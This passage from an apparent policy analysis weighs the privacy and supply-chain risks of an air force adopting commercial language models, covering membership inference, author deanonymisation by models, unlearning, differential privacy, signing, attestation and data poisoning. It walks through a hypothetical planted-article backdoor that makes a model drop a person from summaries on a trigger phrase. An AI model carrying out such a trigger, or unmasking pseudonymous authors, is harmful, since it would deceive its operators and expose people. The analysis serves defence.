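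Some of these successes may not involve memory, since anyone can guess many work email addresses from a name and an employer. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled for clues of this kind in the prompt and found that models recovered far fewer personal details. They concluded that clues explain earlier reports of leakage better than memorisation does. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a procedure that got Llama 2 to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which looks like memorisation. The same procedure also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. A vendor's leakage test is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes comparable text that the model has never seen.

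Model weights hold the most about politicians and celebrities, whom anyone can look up, and the least about people mentioned on a single page, which limits what an intelligence service could learn from them. Less common languages may be a partial exception. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* describes earlier work which found that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less text. The air force should therefore ask for leakage tests in the languages of its intercepts, because tests in English may understate the leakage.

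### Finding out whether a text was in the data

Membership inference usually relies on text from the training data being more predictable to the model than it should be. Researchers score these attacks by AUC, as they do backdoor detectors, so random guessing scores 0.5.

For web-scale training, many attacks are hardly better than guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tried a simple one on Ai2's 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and got an AUC of 0.505. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen texts, the attack caught 1 per cent of the training texts, the same as chance. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compared 18 attacks on newer OLMo models. The best attack averaged an AUC of 0.68 across all stages of training but scored only about 0.6 on the original training data.

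Weak attacks only partly explain the low scores. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to learn how a model behaves with and without a given text in its training data. Few adversaries could afford to do this for a commercial model, yet the attack still scored below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason: each text leaves a weaker signal when the dataset is larger and the model goes through it fewer times. Older studies reported scores around 0.8, but many had compared old training texts with newer unseen ones, so an attack could score well by telling old writing from new.

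Even a much better attack would mislead an adversary who used it on a large pile of documents. Let T be the share of true members it catches, F the share of non-members it wrongly flags, and π the share of candidates that really were in the data. The share of its hits that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose the attack flags 10 per cent of the documents that were in the training data and 1 per cent of those that were not. An adversary tests 10,000 documents, of which 1 per cent were in the data. The attack correctly flags 10 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so only 10 of its 109 flags, or about 9 per cent, are right. If half the documents had been in the data, about 91 per cent of its flags would be right.

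Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues raised this problem in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) and built an attack that could stay precise when members were rare. Many others ignored the problem. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) gives examples of papers that claimed serious privacy risks without allowing for the low share of members, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) criticises recent evaluations for the same omission.

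A successful hit would not reveal any other data to the attacker, either. Hayes and colleagues tested the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 of which were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest one. And if a page was public, learning that a developer collected it is seldom worth the effort. Membership inference therefore gives strand B little support when the data came from the web.

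### How much the training data adds to surveillance

When an analyst asks a model about a person, the model can draw on facts stored in its weights, inferences from the text it is given, or pages it looks up. Only the stored facts depend on personal data in the training set, and premise B2 holds only if those facts matter.

An AI agent can identify people by searching the web and reasoning about what it finds. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the obvious identifiers and gave an agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent). When it gave a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link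 their profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

They also estimate that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, a related method would still find at least 9 per cent of those people, and nine in ten of its answers would be right. That would require a false-match rate of about one in a million, but the researchers tested only 5,000 profiles without a match. Even zero errors in 5,000 tests would be consistent with a true rate of 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. At that rate, a search through 10,000 profiles would produce about six wrong names and have a 9 per cent chance of producing the right one. An intelligence service searching a whole population for a few people would also be looking for very rare matches.

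Cleaner training data would probably not stop such an agent. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorised the forums, but they doubt that LinkedIn profiles were in the training data, and results improved when the models reasoned for longer.

The best evidence that stored data matters comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., December 2026), which tested whether models could identify the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It had apparently learned how the reviewers write and what they work on from their other writing.

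The same model gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit. The figure was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year and 2 per cent for people with no recent activity there. A slightly older model, Claude Opus 5.5, named none of the people who wrote 91 stories when it had rated those writers as unknown to it. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87 per cent of the time when it gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more.

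So B2 is true in a form that *Mind the Gap* did not foresee. The sensitive material is ordinary published writing with a name attached, and the usual privacy filters, which look for phone numbers and passports, would leave it in place. A developer would have to strip out bylines and usernames or drop the writing. Even then, some of the model's ability to identify authors might survive as knowledge of who works on what. Given five keywords about a new research paper, Opus 5.5 named one of its authors 12 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 53 per cent with the title and abstract, and to 76 per cent with the full text.

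Most people in the air force's intercepts have published little under their own names, so the model will seldom recognise them. The greater danger is that it names someone else. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7 on unpublished drafts and it identified Piper from 125 words. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a colleague got the same result with a passage from a book he had published in 2019, which is an easier test. The model failed to identify a friend of Piper's who had written little in public, but it named two other members of the friend's private chat group. Piper suspects that friends pick up each other's writing habits. An analyst who received that answer might open a file on the wrong member of the group.

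The facts in a model's weights are less useful to intelligence services than the data they already have, because the facts have no date or source and some are false. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which four points of time and place were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in mobile-phone datasets. A data broker's file of phone locations contains thousands of such points, so Khlaaf and colleagues are right to worry about agencies buying such data without a warrant. Intercepted messages are more useful still, because they are current and come from the people under investigation.

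The model adds the ability to read large amounts of text with little human labor. It can go through every message, connect a nickname in one to a job in another, and check the result against a purchased file. Governments used to need many analysts for that, which limited how many people they could watch. This ability comes from training on language in general, so a model trained without any private addresses would still have it. The prejudiced associations that Khlaaf warned about in 2026 would also remain, since a model can link a dialect or a district with suspicion without storing anybody's name.

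The air force can test how much the stored material affects its own results by running the same intercepts twice, once with the real names and once with invented names from the same community. If the model stops suggesting a person when the name changes, it was relying on something other than the messages. A third run, with names from a different community, would show whether it was reacting to the group. None of these runs requires access to the weights. For the maintenance records, the air force could remove the mechanics' names before giving the text to the model.

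### Using a public model against the people in its data

An adversary who buys access to the same models can already do everything that Desai and colleagues did. Soldiers and officials who post often under a pseudonym are the most exposed. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could identify important employees this way and build relationships with them online. An adversary could also imitate them. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and the name of the forum. For 74 of the 166 accounts that the model both rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the right person. The researchers did not test human readers, so it is unclear whether the imitations would fool a colleague.

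Vendors could make this harder than they do. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for only 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's programming interface, but for 323 of them when they used Claude Code, its coding tool. The product around a model evidently affects how often it declines. An adversary could avoid such controls by downloading an open model, but for now would lose some accuracy. The open model in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named 5 per cent of the conference reviewers.

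This second claim of strand B is therefore sound for people with a large body of public writing. It does not justify rejecting the model, but it gives the air force a reason to check whether the model can recognise writing by its staff. Desai and colleagues found that a model's answer when asked how familiar it is with a name or username predicts fairly well whether it can recognise that person's writing. A security officer should not run this check by typing a list of staff pseudonyms into a public chatbot. Khlaaf and colleagues quote Craig Martell, of the Department of Defense's digital and AI office, who said that any input to a public tool is "analogous to a public release of that information". The officer could ask the copy on the classified network instead, without that risk.

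### Getting at what the military added

Suppose the air force fine-tunes the model on 50,000 intercepted messages to improve its summaries. Membership inference hardly matters for web pages, but it matters a great deal here, because an enemy that could establish that one of its messages was in the fine-tuning data would know the air force was reading that channel and would stop using it.

The attack would also be easier because developers often go through a small fine-tuning set several times, and repetition makes a text easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another for just as long on half the data, so that it saw every text twice. The attack's AUC was 0.620 against the first model and 0.744 against the second. With a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Those were original training runs, so they only suggest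 what would happen in fine-tuning. The base rate would also help an enemy testing messages from a channel it already suspects. Half the messages it tests might be members, which in the worked example was enough to make 91 per cent of the hits correct.

All of this assumes that the enemy can query the model. Most of the attacks that Shi and colleagues tested also need the probability the model gives to each token, which many products do not reveal. Khlaaf and colleagues object that even a military-only model would be open to attacks through "observed model predictions alone", but they do not address who can observe the predictions. Outsiders cannot query a model on a classified network, but if an armed force fine-tuned a public recruitment chatbot on internal files, anyone could try to extract them, and the force should assume that some people would succeed.

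That leaves insiders, stolen weights, and outputs that leave the network, for example in a report for an ally. Insiders are the most difficult of these. An air force can control who may open each file, but fine-tuning mixes the contents of all the files in one set of weights, and anyone who may use the model can ask about any of them. An analyst cleared for one country could come across material about an agent in another. The force can avoid this by leaving secret documents out of fine-tuning and instead giving the model, at the time of use, only the ones that the user is allowed to see.

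The air force's examples could also leave the network through the vendor. If the contract let the vendor reuse them to improve its commercial model, they would end up in a product that anyone can query. The third claim of strand B has a lot of force against a model that the public can reach, but little against one on a closed network, provided that the contract forbids such reuse and the secret files stay out of the weights.

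### Taking personal data out again

Khlaaf and colleagues rely on *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 paper by Bertran, Tang and colleagues, for the unlearning part of premise B4. The word "simple" in the paper's subtitle, "Simple Models are Vulnerable", is important.

The attack is easiest to follow for a model that fits a straight line to data. Let θ be its weights before somebody's record is deleted and θ′ its weights after retraining without that record. The difference is approximately

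θ′ − θ ≈ H⁻¹g,

where g is the pull that the deleted record exerted on the weights, and H describes how strongly all the other records hold the weights in place. An attacker who has both sets of weights, and can estimate H from similar public data, can solve for g. In a straight-line model, g is just the deleted record multiplied by a number, so the attacker recovers the record. The request for privacy is what exposes it.

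A commercial language model has billions of weights and no such simple relation between a record and its effect on them, and an outsider sees neither version of the weights. The paper is therefore weak evidence about the models that armed forces buy. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) gives a better reason to distrust unlearning in large models, citing audits in which information stayed recoverable after developers had greatly reduced the model's tendency to give it directly. Later training can also change what a model outputs, so a vendor's unlearning test on its commercial model would not cover the air force's fine-tuned version, and someone would have to repeat the test on that version.

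The vendor could instead delete the records and train a new model from scratch. This removes the records if the vendor finds every copy, but it costs as much as building the original model. People who delete their own posts achieve even less, because their writing stays in existing weights, as Desai and colleagues note, and the next model may be trained on archived copies.

Filtering personal data before training is cheaper but never complete. CommonPool's compilers used software to detect and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. The auditors' own tool for detecting names and numbers misidentified random digits as bank account numbers. Hong and colleagues also mention research in which removing some personal details led a model to memorise others that remained. Filtering is still worth doing because it reduces the number of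 details anyone could extract, but a vendor cannot use it to promise that none are left.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise during training, so that no single record can affect the result much. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

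Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The numbers ε and δ measure how much privacy is lost, and smaller is better. The guarantee limits membership inference, so that an attack with a false-alarm rate F can catch at most a fraction e^ε × F + δ of the true members. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can catch at most 2.7 per cent of them.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each record, but web data can contain many records about the same person. If a record is one web page and a person appears on 20 pages, the guarantee for that person weakens from ε to 20ε. With ε = 1, the limit becomes a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. The noise also makes models less accurate, and a vendor cannot add the guarantee to a model it has already trained. Lermen and colleagues observe that differential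 privacy was designed for structured databases and does not deal with attacks like theirs, which use posts that are still online. Differential privacy is better suited to a small fine-tuning set, because the air force could count how many records concern each person.

B4 is true of current large commercial models, although not for the reason Khlaaf and colleagues emphasise. The claim matters less than they suggest, because whether the personal data can do harm also depends on who can query the model and what they use it for.

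### Extending data rules to models

Khlaaf and colleagues want limits on the flow of personal data to also apply to models trained on that data. The US executive order of February 2024 does not cover such models. Under that order, a company might be unable to sell a dataset to a buyer in a "country of concern" but free to sell a model trained on it, and the buyer could get many of the same insights from the model.

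The case is convincing for some models. For example, a broker that may not sell the location histories of a million phones to a foreign buyer could instead train a model on them to predict where a named person sleeps, and sell access to the model. A rule that permitted this would be easy to evade.

The same rule is much harder to apply to a model trained on the open web. Nearly every general-purpose model contains some personal data, so the rule would cover almost the whole industry and could not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Regulators cannot count the people in a set of weights as they can in a dataset. They would have to test the model's output, and the experiments on books show that the results depend heavily on the model and on how hard the testers try. Foreign developers can also collect the same public pages themselves, and nobody can recall an open model that people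 have already downloaded.

California's and Oregon's privacy laws are also an obstacle, because they exempt much of the information that people have made public. European law, by contrast, protects personal data wherever it comes from. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink the American exemption, since someone who posted a résumé in 2015 to find work did not agree to let it be used to train an AI system. Doing so would strengthen the case for AI Now's proposal, but foreign developers could still collect the pages.

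A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could cover models trained on data whose sale the government already restricts, such as brokers' location files, and leave web-trained models to ordinary privacy law. This rule would not address Desai and colleagues' results, which came from public writing. It also would not stop a government from giving purchased files and intercepted messages to a model trained on neither. AI Now's separate proposal, to limit the purposes for which agencies may collect and share personal data, comes closer to addressing that problem because it applies whichever model the agency uses.

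## What supply-chain controls can and cannot prove

So far the air force has relied on what the vendor discloses and on tests of the finished model. The vendor could also offer evidence about how it made the model, such as signed files, a list of components, or a report from the processors that did the training. Most of this evidence shows that nobody changed a file after it was recorded. It does not show that the file was harmless to begin with, and a web page written by an enemy is already poisoned when the developer first copies it.

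### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code under SHA-256, the usual choice. If a developer hashes a page on the day it collects it and again before training, matching codes show that the text is the same. The developer can extend this check to a whole dataset by freezing a snapshot, which means adding nothing more to the dataset, hashing every file, and training only on that version.

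Hashing every page of training data takes little computing time or storage, even for a leading model. Fifteen trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 60 terabytes. One processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would finish in about 17 hours, and a hundred cores would need ten minutes. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, the hashes of all 15 billion pages take up about 480 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. The raw pages are larger than the cleaned text, but hashing them would still take very little computation compared with training.

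An intruder who alters a page can also replace its hash, so the developer needs to sign the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign. An integrity claim identifies the exact model the developer released, a provenance claim states how and from what the developer made it, and a property claim might give a test score. The signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true. If the claim turns out to be false, the buyer can stop trusting the signer, but an air force may already have acted on the model's output.

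The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the whole list once. This prevents someone from pairing genuine weights with an altered settings file. The signer can use its own long-term key or Sigstore, an open-source system that can limit the damage from a stolen key by issuing short-lived certificates tied to an identity. Sigstore can also sign datasets, as *Sentry* (2025) describes.

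Several companies already sign models they distribute for download. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, and IBM signs its Granite models, partly to get feedback on the method. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signature at download is still a manual step, so few buyers benefit automatically.

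A signature can also reveal changes only to the files it covers, and only those made after signing. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and signing. It recommends signing both after training and before publication, and checking the signature immediately before loading the model. Many developers sign the weights but not the accompanying files, which Arif and colleagues changed in their attack. They acknowledge that signing the whole release would have stopped it, but say that this is rare on open model-sharing sites. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add details of training data to the standard, so a valid signature on a model may reveal nothing about its training data.

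### Build records and bills of materials

Software companies use a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) to grade the evidence of how a program was built. This evidence is a record of the builder, the process and the inputs, according to SLSA's *Tracks*. SLSA's *Build* sets three levels. At level 1 the record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2 a hosted platform generates and signs it, which prevents tampering after the build. At level 3 the platform also keeps the signing key from the people running the build, so they would need to find a serious flaw in the platform to forge a record.

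If a vendor trained its model on an SLSA level 3 platform, an employee could not easily swap the dataset and sign a false record, but the buyer would still have to trust the platform. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a poisoned model with a valid record, because nobody can repeat a training run exactly. They add that SLSA and similar frameworks cannot properly represent a model built from several datasets and other models.

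Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the process. Steps such as cleaning text give the same result every time, so an inspector can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training itself then depends on attestation. In the air force's case, a cleared inspector could run the vendor's filters on the raw snapshot and confirm that they produce exactly the dataset the vendor declared. The inspector would also learn what the filters remove.

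An AI bill of materials puts such information into a form that software can read. The two main formats are both formal standards. CycloneDX is ECMA-424, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes, and SPDX is ISO/IEC 5962. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of what these documents should contain. The list has ten entries for each dataset, including a hash, the sources, the methods of collection and labelling, and whether the data includes personal or national security information.

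These entries describe whole datasets, so a vendor could give the collection method as "web crawling" without naming a single site. The list is voluntary, and the working group says that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Scanning works for ordinary software because researchers publish the flaws they find, and a buyer can look up whether it has the faulty component. There is no established equivalent for poisoned web pages. The document takes little work to write if the developer kept its records, but will have gaps if it did not. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers ordinary software, which the air force also needs to check.

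### One attested training run, step by step

With hardware attestation, the processor records what ran, so the developer doesn't have to be trusted to keep that record. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including its administrator, in a trusted execution environment. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip signs a report of what ran, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for language models, built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for training. With ordinary signing added at each end, a run would go as follows.

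1. The vendor freezes the dataset, hashes every document and signs the list.
2. An inspector sends the vendor a fresh random number, which the final report must include so that the vendor cannot reuse an old report.
3. The training machine starts an isolated virtual machine, and the Intel processor hashes the software as it loads. The GPU supplies its own signed report, which the virtual machine checks before sending it any data.
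4. The training program reads documents in random order from an ordinary disk, which the isolation does not protect. It hashes each document as it reads it and updates a running total.
5. When training ends, the program hashes the weights. It combines this hash with the dataset total, the hashes of the code and settings, and the GPU's report.
6. The Intel processor signs the combined record.
7. The inspector checks the signatures against reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the dataset total with the vendor's signed list.
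8. The air force's own machine hashes the installed weights before loading them and compares the result with the record.

Step 4 needs a special kind of hash because an ordinary one depends on the order of the documents. In simplified form, the program turns each document d into a very large number h(d) and keeps the sum:

T = h(d₁) + h(d₂) + … + h(dₙ), modulo a fixed large number.

Reordering the documents does not change T, but editing, adding or dropping a document does. If the program reads the whole dataset twice, the inspector should expect 2T.

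The vendor has to repeat the process for each round of fine-tuning and for any compression of the model, using the weights from each stage as the input to the next. If it skips a stage, the air force has no evidence about what happened during that stage. The inspector needs only the hashes, so the vendor can prove which dataset it used without revealing the contents, which removes much of the commercial excuse for secrecy.

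### Why nobody can yet attest a leading model

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations, but leading developers train on thousands of machines, and the overhead at that scale is unknown. In June 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reported that NVIDIA's early version worked on only one machine at a time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that the H100 also left direct links between GPUs unprotected, so data had to take a slower route through the host. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links. But in April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus wrote that hardware attestation did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs. Proposals for a common format are also at an early stage, and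 one covering the whole path from training data to output was still an internet draft in August.

Attestation is also more convincing against a hacker or a rogue employee than against the vendor itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker may control the machine's operating system but not its hardware, and exclude physical attacks such as swapping a GPU. The vendor, or the cloud company it rents from, keeps the machines in its own building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that chip makers have accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed, and that customers therefore have to trust cloud companies to guard the hardware.

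Attesting a model while it runs is much more practical. The same survey reports an overhead of under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The air force could ask for this attestation now. It would show which weights are loaded, even though staff cannot inspect them, and would reveal an unannounced update.

Proof-of-training-data schemes try to reach the same goal by recomputation. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to the data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training, and checks that the result is close enough, since an exact match is impossible. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 50, at about 5 per cent of the cost of training. If the developer lied about 100 intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them is

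1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 per cent.

But if an insider slipped a few hundred extra documents into a single interval, the chance of catching this is only 5 per cent, and the change in the weights might be too small to notice anyway. Another approach, zero-knowledge proofs, lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues judge that these proofs do not meet all the requirements they set, which include efficiency and scale. Both methods are still experimental for models of this size.

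A perfect version of any of these schemes would prove that the vendor trained on the dataset it declared. The proof would still be valid if that dataset contained a poisoned page.

### What security agencies advise about web data

The US National Security Agency addressed this problem in May 2025, together with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is non-binding guidance, but its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It recommends that developers sign their original datasets and that whoever later changes one sign the new version. This applies to RLHF data too. If a stored dataset fails its certificate check at the start of training, the developer should stop and audit it.

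The agencies' advice on web data depends on how the developer gets it. For lists of web addresses and Wikipedia's snapshots, they recommend the hashes, random copying order and review periods that Carlini and colleagues proposed, although NSA concedes that reviewers may miss subtle changes. These measures don't protect general web crawls, so for those the agencies recommend trusting material only when it appears on many different sites. They also advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until some kind of "trust infrastructure" exists.

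The agencies' guidance is some of the best official support for AI Now's argument, though it stops short of the conclusion, since a large developer may be able to afford the checks. The agencies advise buyers of a finished model to be cautious if the developer offers no assurances about its data, and to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the model is free from "known compromised data". A developer that never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign such a certificate. The agencies also ask developers to describe their filters and supply test results showing how well the filters work, which is more useful.

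The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, as long as those examples are few. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may not help and can even backfire.

Eight countries issued further guidance in March 2026, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). It tells buyers to require an AI bill of materials, test outside data on isolated machines, and treat all web content as untrusted. It also states that a hash or signature "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover changes made before publication. The guidance recommends rebuilding a model from its components and comparing checksums, but this does not work for a large trained model.

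### Screening pages, choosing sources and vetting people

Screening examines a page's content, so it can stop a page that was harmful from the start. People cannot read enough pages to do this themselves. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take one person roughly 375,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Developers therefore use software to remove duplicates and poor writing, and some use a language model to classify each page.

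Classification is affordable if the screening model is small. Running a model takes about two calculations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Screening a dataset with a model of s weights, before training one of N weights on it, therefore adds a share of roughly

2s / 6N = s / 3N

to the cost of training. For a screening model with 1 billion weights and a main model that uses 100 billion, that is about 0.3 per cent. If the screening model were as large as the main one, it would add a third.

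False alarms matter less here than in tests of a finished model, because the developer can discard anything suspicious, and losing one page in a thousand would hardly affect the result. Recognising the poison is harder. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for language and quality filters, an attacker would have to plant about 18 times as many comments to make up for those removed. That is a substantial burden for a lone hacker but a small one for a government. A filter designed to catch known attacks could do better until the attackers changed their wording.

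The NSA calls filtering malicious data "a best-effort endeavor" and considers prescribing precise methods impractical. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The air force should therefore treat a vendor's screening results as evidence only about the kinds of poison the vendor tested for, in the languages it tested.

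An allowlist restricts collection to websites that the developer has chosen. It blocks unknown sites, but it still lets in reader comments on a listed newspaper's articles and anything an attacker adds to a listed site after breaking into it. It also leaves the developer with much less text, especially in languages with few large websites. The NSA guidance describes such judgements about which domains to trust as insufficient for web crawls, so it favours agreement between many sites. But the Pravda network publishes the same claims on many sites, so a simple count would make them look trustworthy and would reject a genuine report that only one local newspaper carried. An allowlist is much more practical for the small dataset used to fine-tune a military version, because the air force can approve every source.

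People who rate answers or prepare data need a different kind of check. Background checks are routine in defence work, but a vendor would struggle to apply them to every contractor who helped train its commercial model, some of whom finished their work long ago. It could, however, use cleared staff for the military fine-tuning. If each rater also signed their scores, as the NSA guidance implies, the vendor could later find everything a suspected saboteur had done and retrain without it. Having several raters score the same answers would expose someone who was careless throughout, but it might miss a rater who marked honestly except on one subject.

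Reese and colleagues conclude from IARPA's programme that no single organisation can fully vet the public data and outside models it uses. They recommend combining careful sourcing, provenance checks, filtering and monitoring.

### One poisoned page, from website to air force

Suppose a hostile intelligence service runs a small news site in a language used in communications the air force intercepts. It publishes several hundred fluent articles meant to teach a model to leave a person out of a summary when an unusual phrase appears. No experiment has shown that this would work, but the controls should not depend on the attack failing. In April a public web archive copies one of the articles, and the vendor later downloads the archive.

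An allowlist would stop the article if the site were not on the list, but the service could then try again in the comments of a national newspaper. Screening might also stop it, particularly if the service reused the same wording in many articles and the software removed them as duplicates. A well-written article with unique wording would probably pass.

After the vendor freezes and signs the dataset, the controls protect the poisoned article like any other. Its hash matches because nobody has altered it since April. The training hardware includes it in the dataset total, which agrees with the signed list. The build record names the right dataset, and the bill of materials correctly describes that dataset as a web crawl. The raters see only the model's answers, which look normal without the phrase. The signature on the finished model also passes the air force's check.

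If a dishonest employee adds the article after the vendor has signed the dataset, the total from the training hardware will not match the signed list, and the inspector will reject the model. If the employee adds it before the signing, the total will match, and only a signed log of changes might show who added it.

The records become more useful if someone later discovers the site. An allied intelligence service might warn the air force about it in September. If the vendor kept a hash of each raw page, an inspector could hash the archived article and check for a match without seeing any other training data. The vendor could then identify every model trained on the article. It could not be sure of removing the article's influence from the weights, but the air force would know which model to stop using for intercepts.

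### Which control helps with which threat

The table summarises how far each control helps, assuming that somebody checks the results.

| Control | Change after collection | Poison at source | Insider tampering | Exposure of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and frozen snapshots | Detect it | No help | Detect it if the insider cannot replace the hashes | No help |
| Signed datasets and weights | Detect it after signing | No help | Detect it after signing | No help |
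| Build records, SLSA level 3 | Show which dataset version the run used | No help | Make tampering during the run much harder | No help |
| AI bill of materials | Helps if it includes hashes | Helps trace a source after a warning | Little help | Shows that the data is present |
| Hardware attestation | Detects it against a signed list | No help | Detects changes during the run, except by physical attack | Can confirm that the developer used differential privacy |
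| Proof by recomputation | Detects large changes | No help | Likely to miss small changes | No help |
| Data screening | May catch harmful changes | Stops some of it | May catch bad data added before screening | Removes some of the data |
| Source allowlist | No help | Stops unlisted sites | No help | Helps if the listed sites hold little personal data |
| Vetted staff and signed ratings | Little help | No help | Deters it and helps trace it | Reduces the risk of leaks by staff |

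Most of the controls do little to protect personal data, since a signed dataset can still contain home addresses. NCSC-NZ recommends removing or disguising sensitive details before training, and notes that this limits the damage from extraction but does not prevent extraction. Attestation can support the stronger guarantee of differential privacy. In the design that *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes, trusted hardware adds the noise that differential privacy requires and spot-checks calculations done by ordinary GPUs, so an auditor need not rely on the developer's claims. The GPUs do most of the computation because training a large model entirely inside the older kind of protected processor is often impractical. The hardware that attests a running model also encrypts the text the model processes, which would help keep the air force's intercepts from the machines' administrators.

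The controls lower p₁, the probability that poison reaches the training data, only in part. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of poison arriving through the web at 20 per cent and through an insider at 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined chance is

1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 24 per cent.

Perfect integrity controls would remove the insider's share and leave 20 per cent. To go lower, the vendor would have to improve its screening or use fewer sources.

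For the maintenance records, the air force could reasonably settle for a bill of materials and a signed release that it checks each time it loads the model. For the intercepts, it should also ask for screening results in the relevant languages and a searchable list of page hashes. It should ask for hardware attestation of the military fine-tuning, which may be small enough to run on one machine. The web pages came in during the original training, and for that the air force will have to rely on the vendor's signed statement.

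## What military purchasing rules require

A vendor has little reason to hand over page hashes or screening results unless a law or contract requires it. If the air force in the example were American, it would find a law that names data poisoning as a risk, but no sign yet of a contract rule requiring vendors to act on it. The purchasing rules also provide a test of premise A1, that military systems need traceability.

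### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

Congress directs the Department of Defense through a yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the part closest to AI Now's concern, orders the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as insiders, tampering, and the exposure or theft of data. The technology covered includes a system's code, its weights and the "data used in the development of such system". On a plain reading, that data includes the web pages used to train a commercial model as well as any military documents used in fine-tuning.

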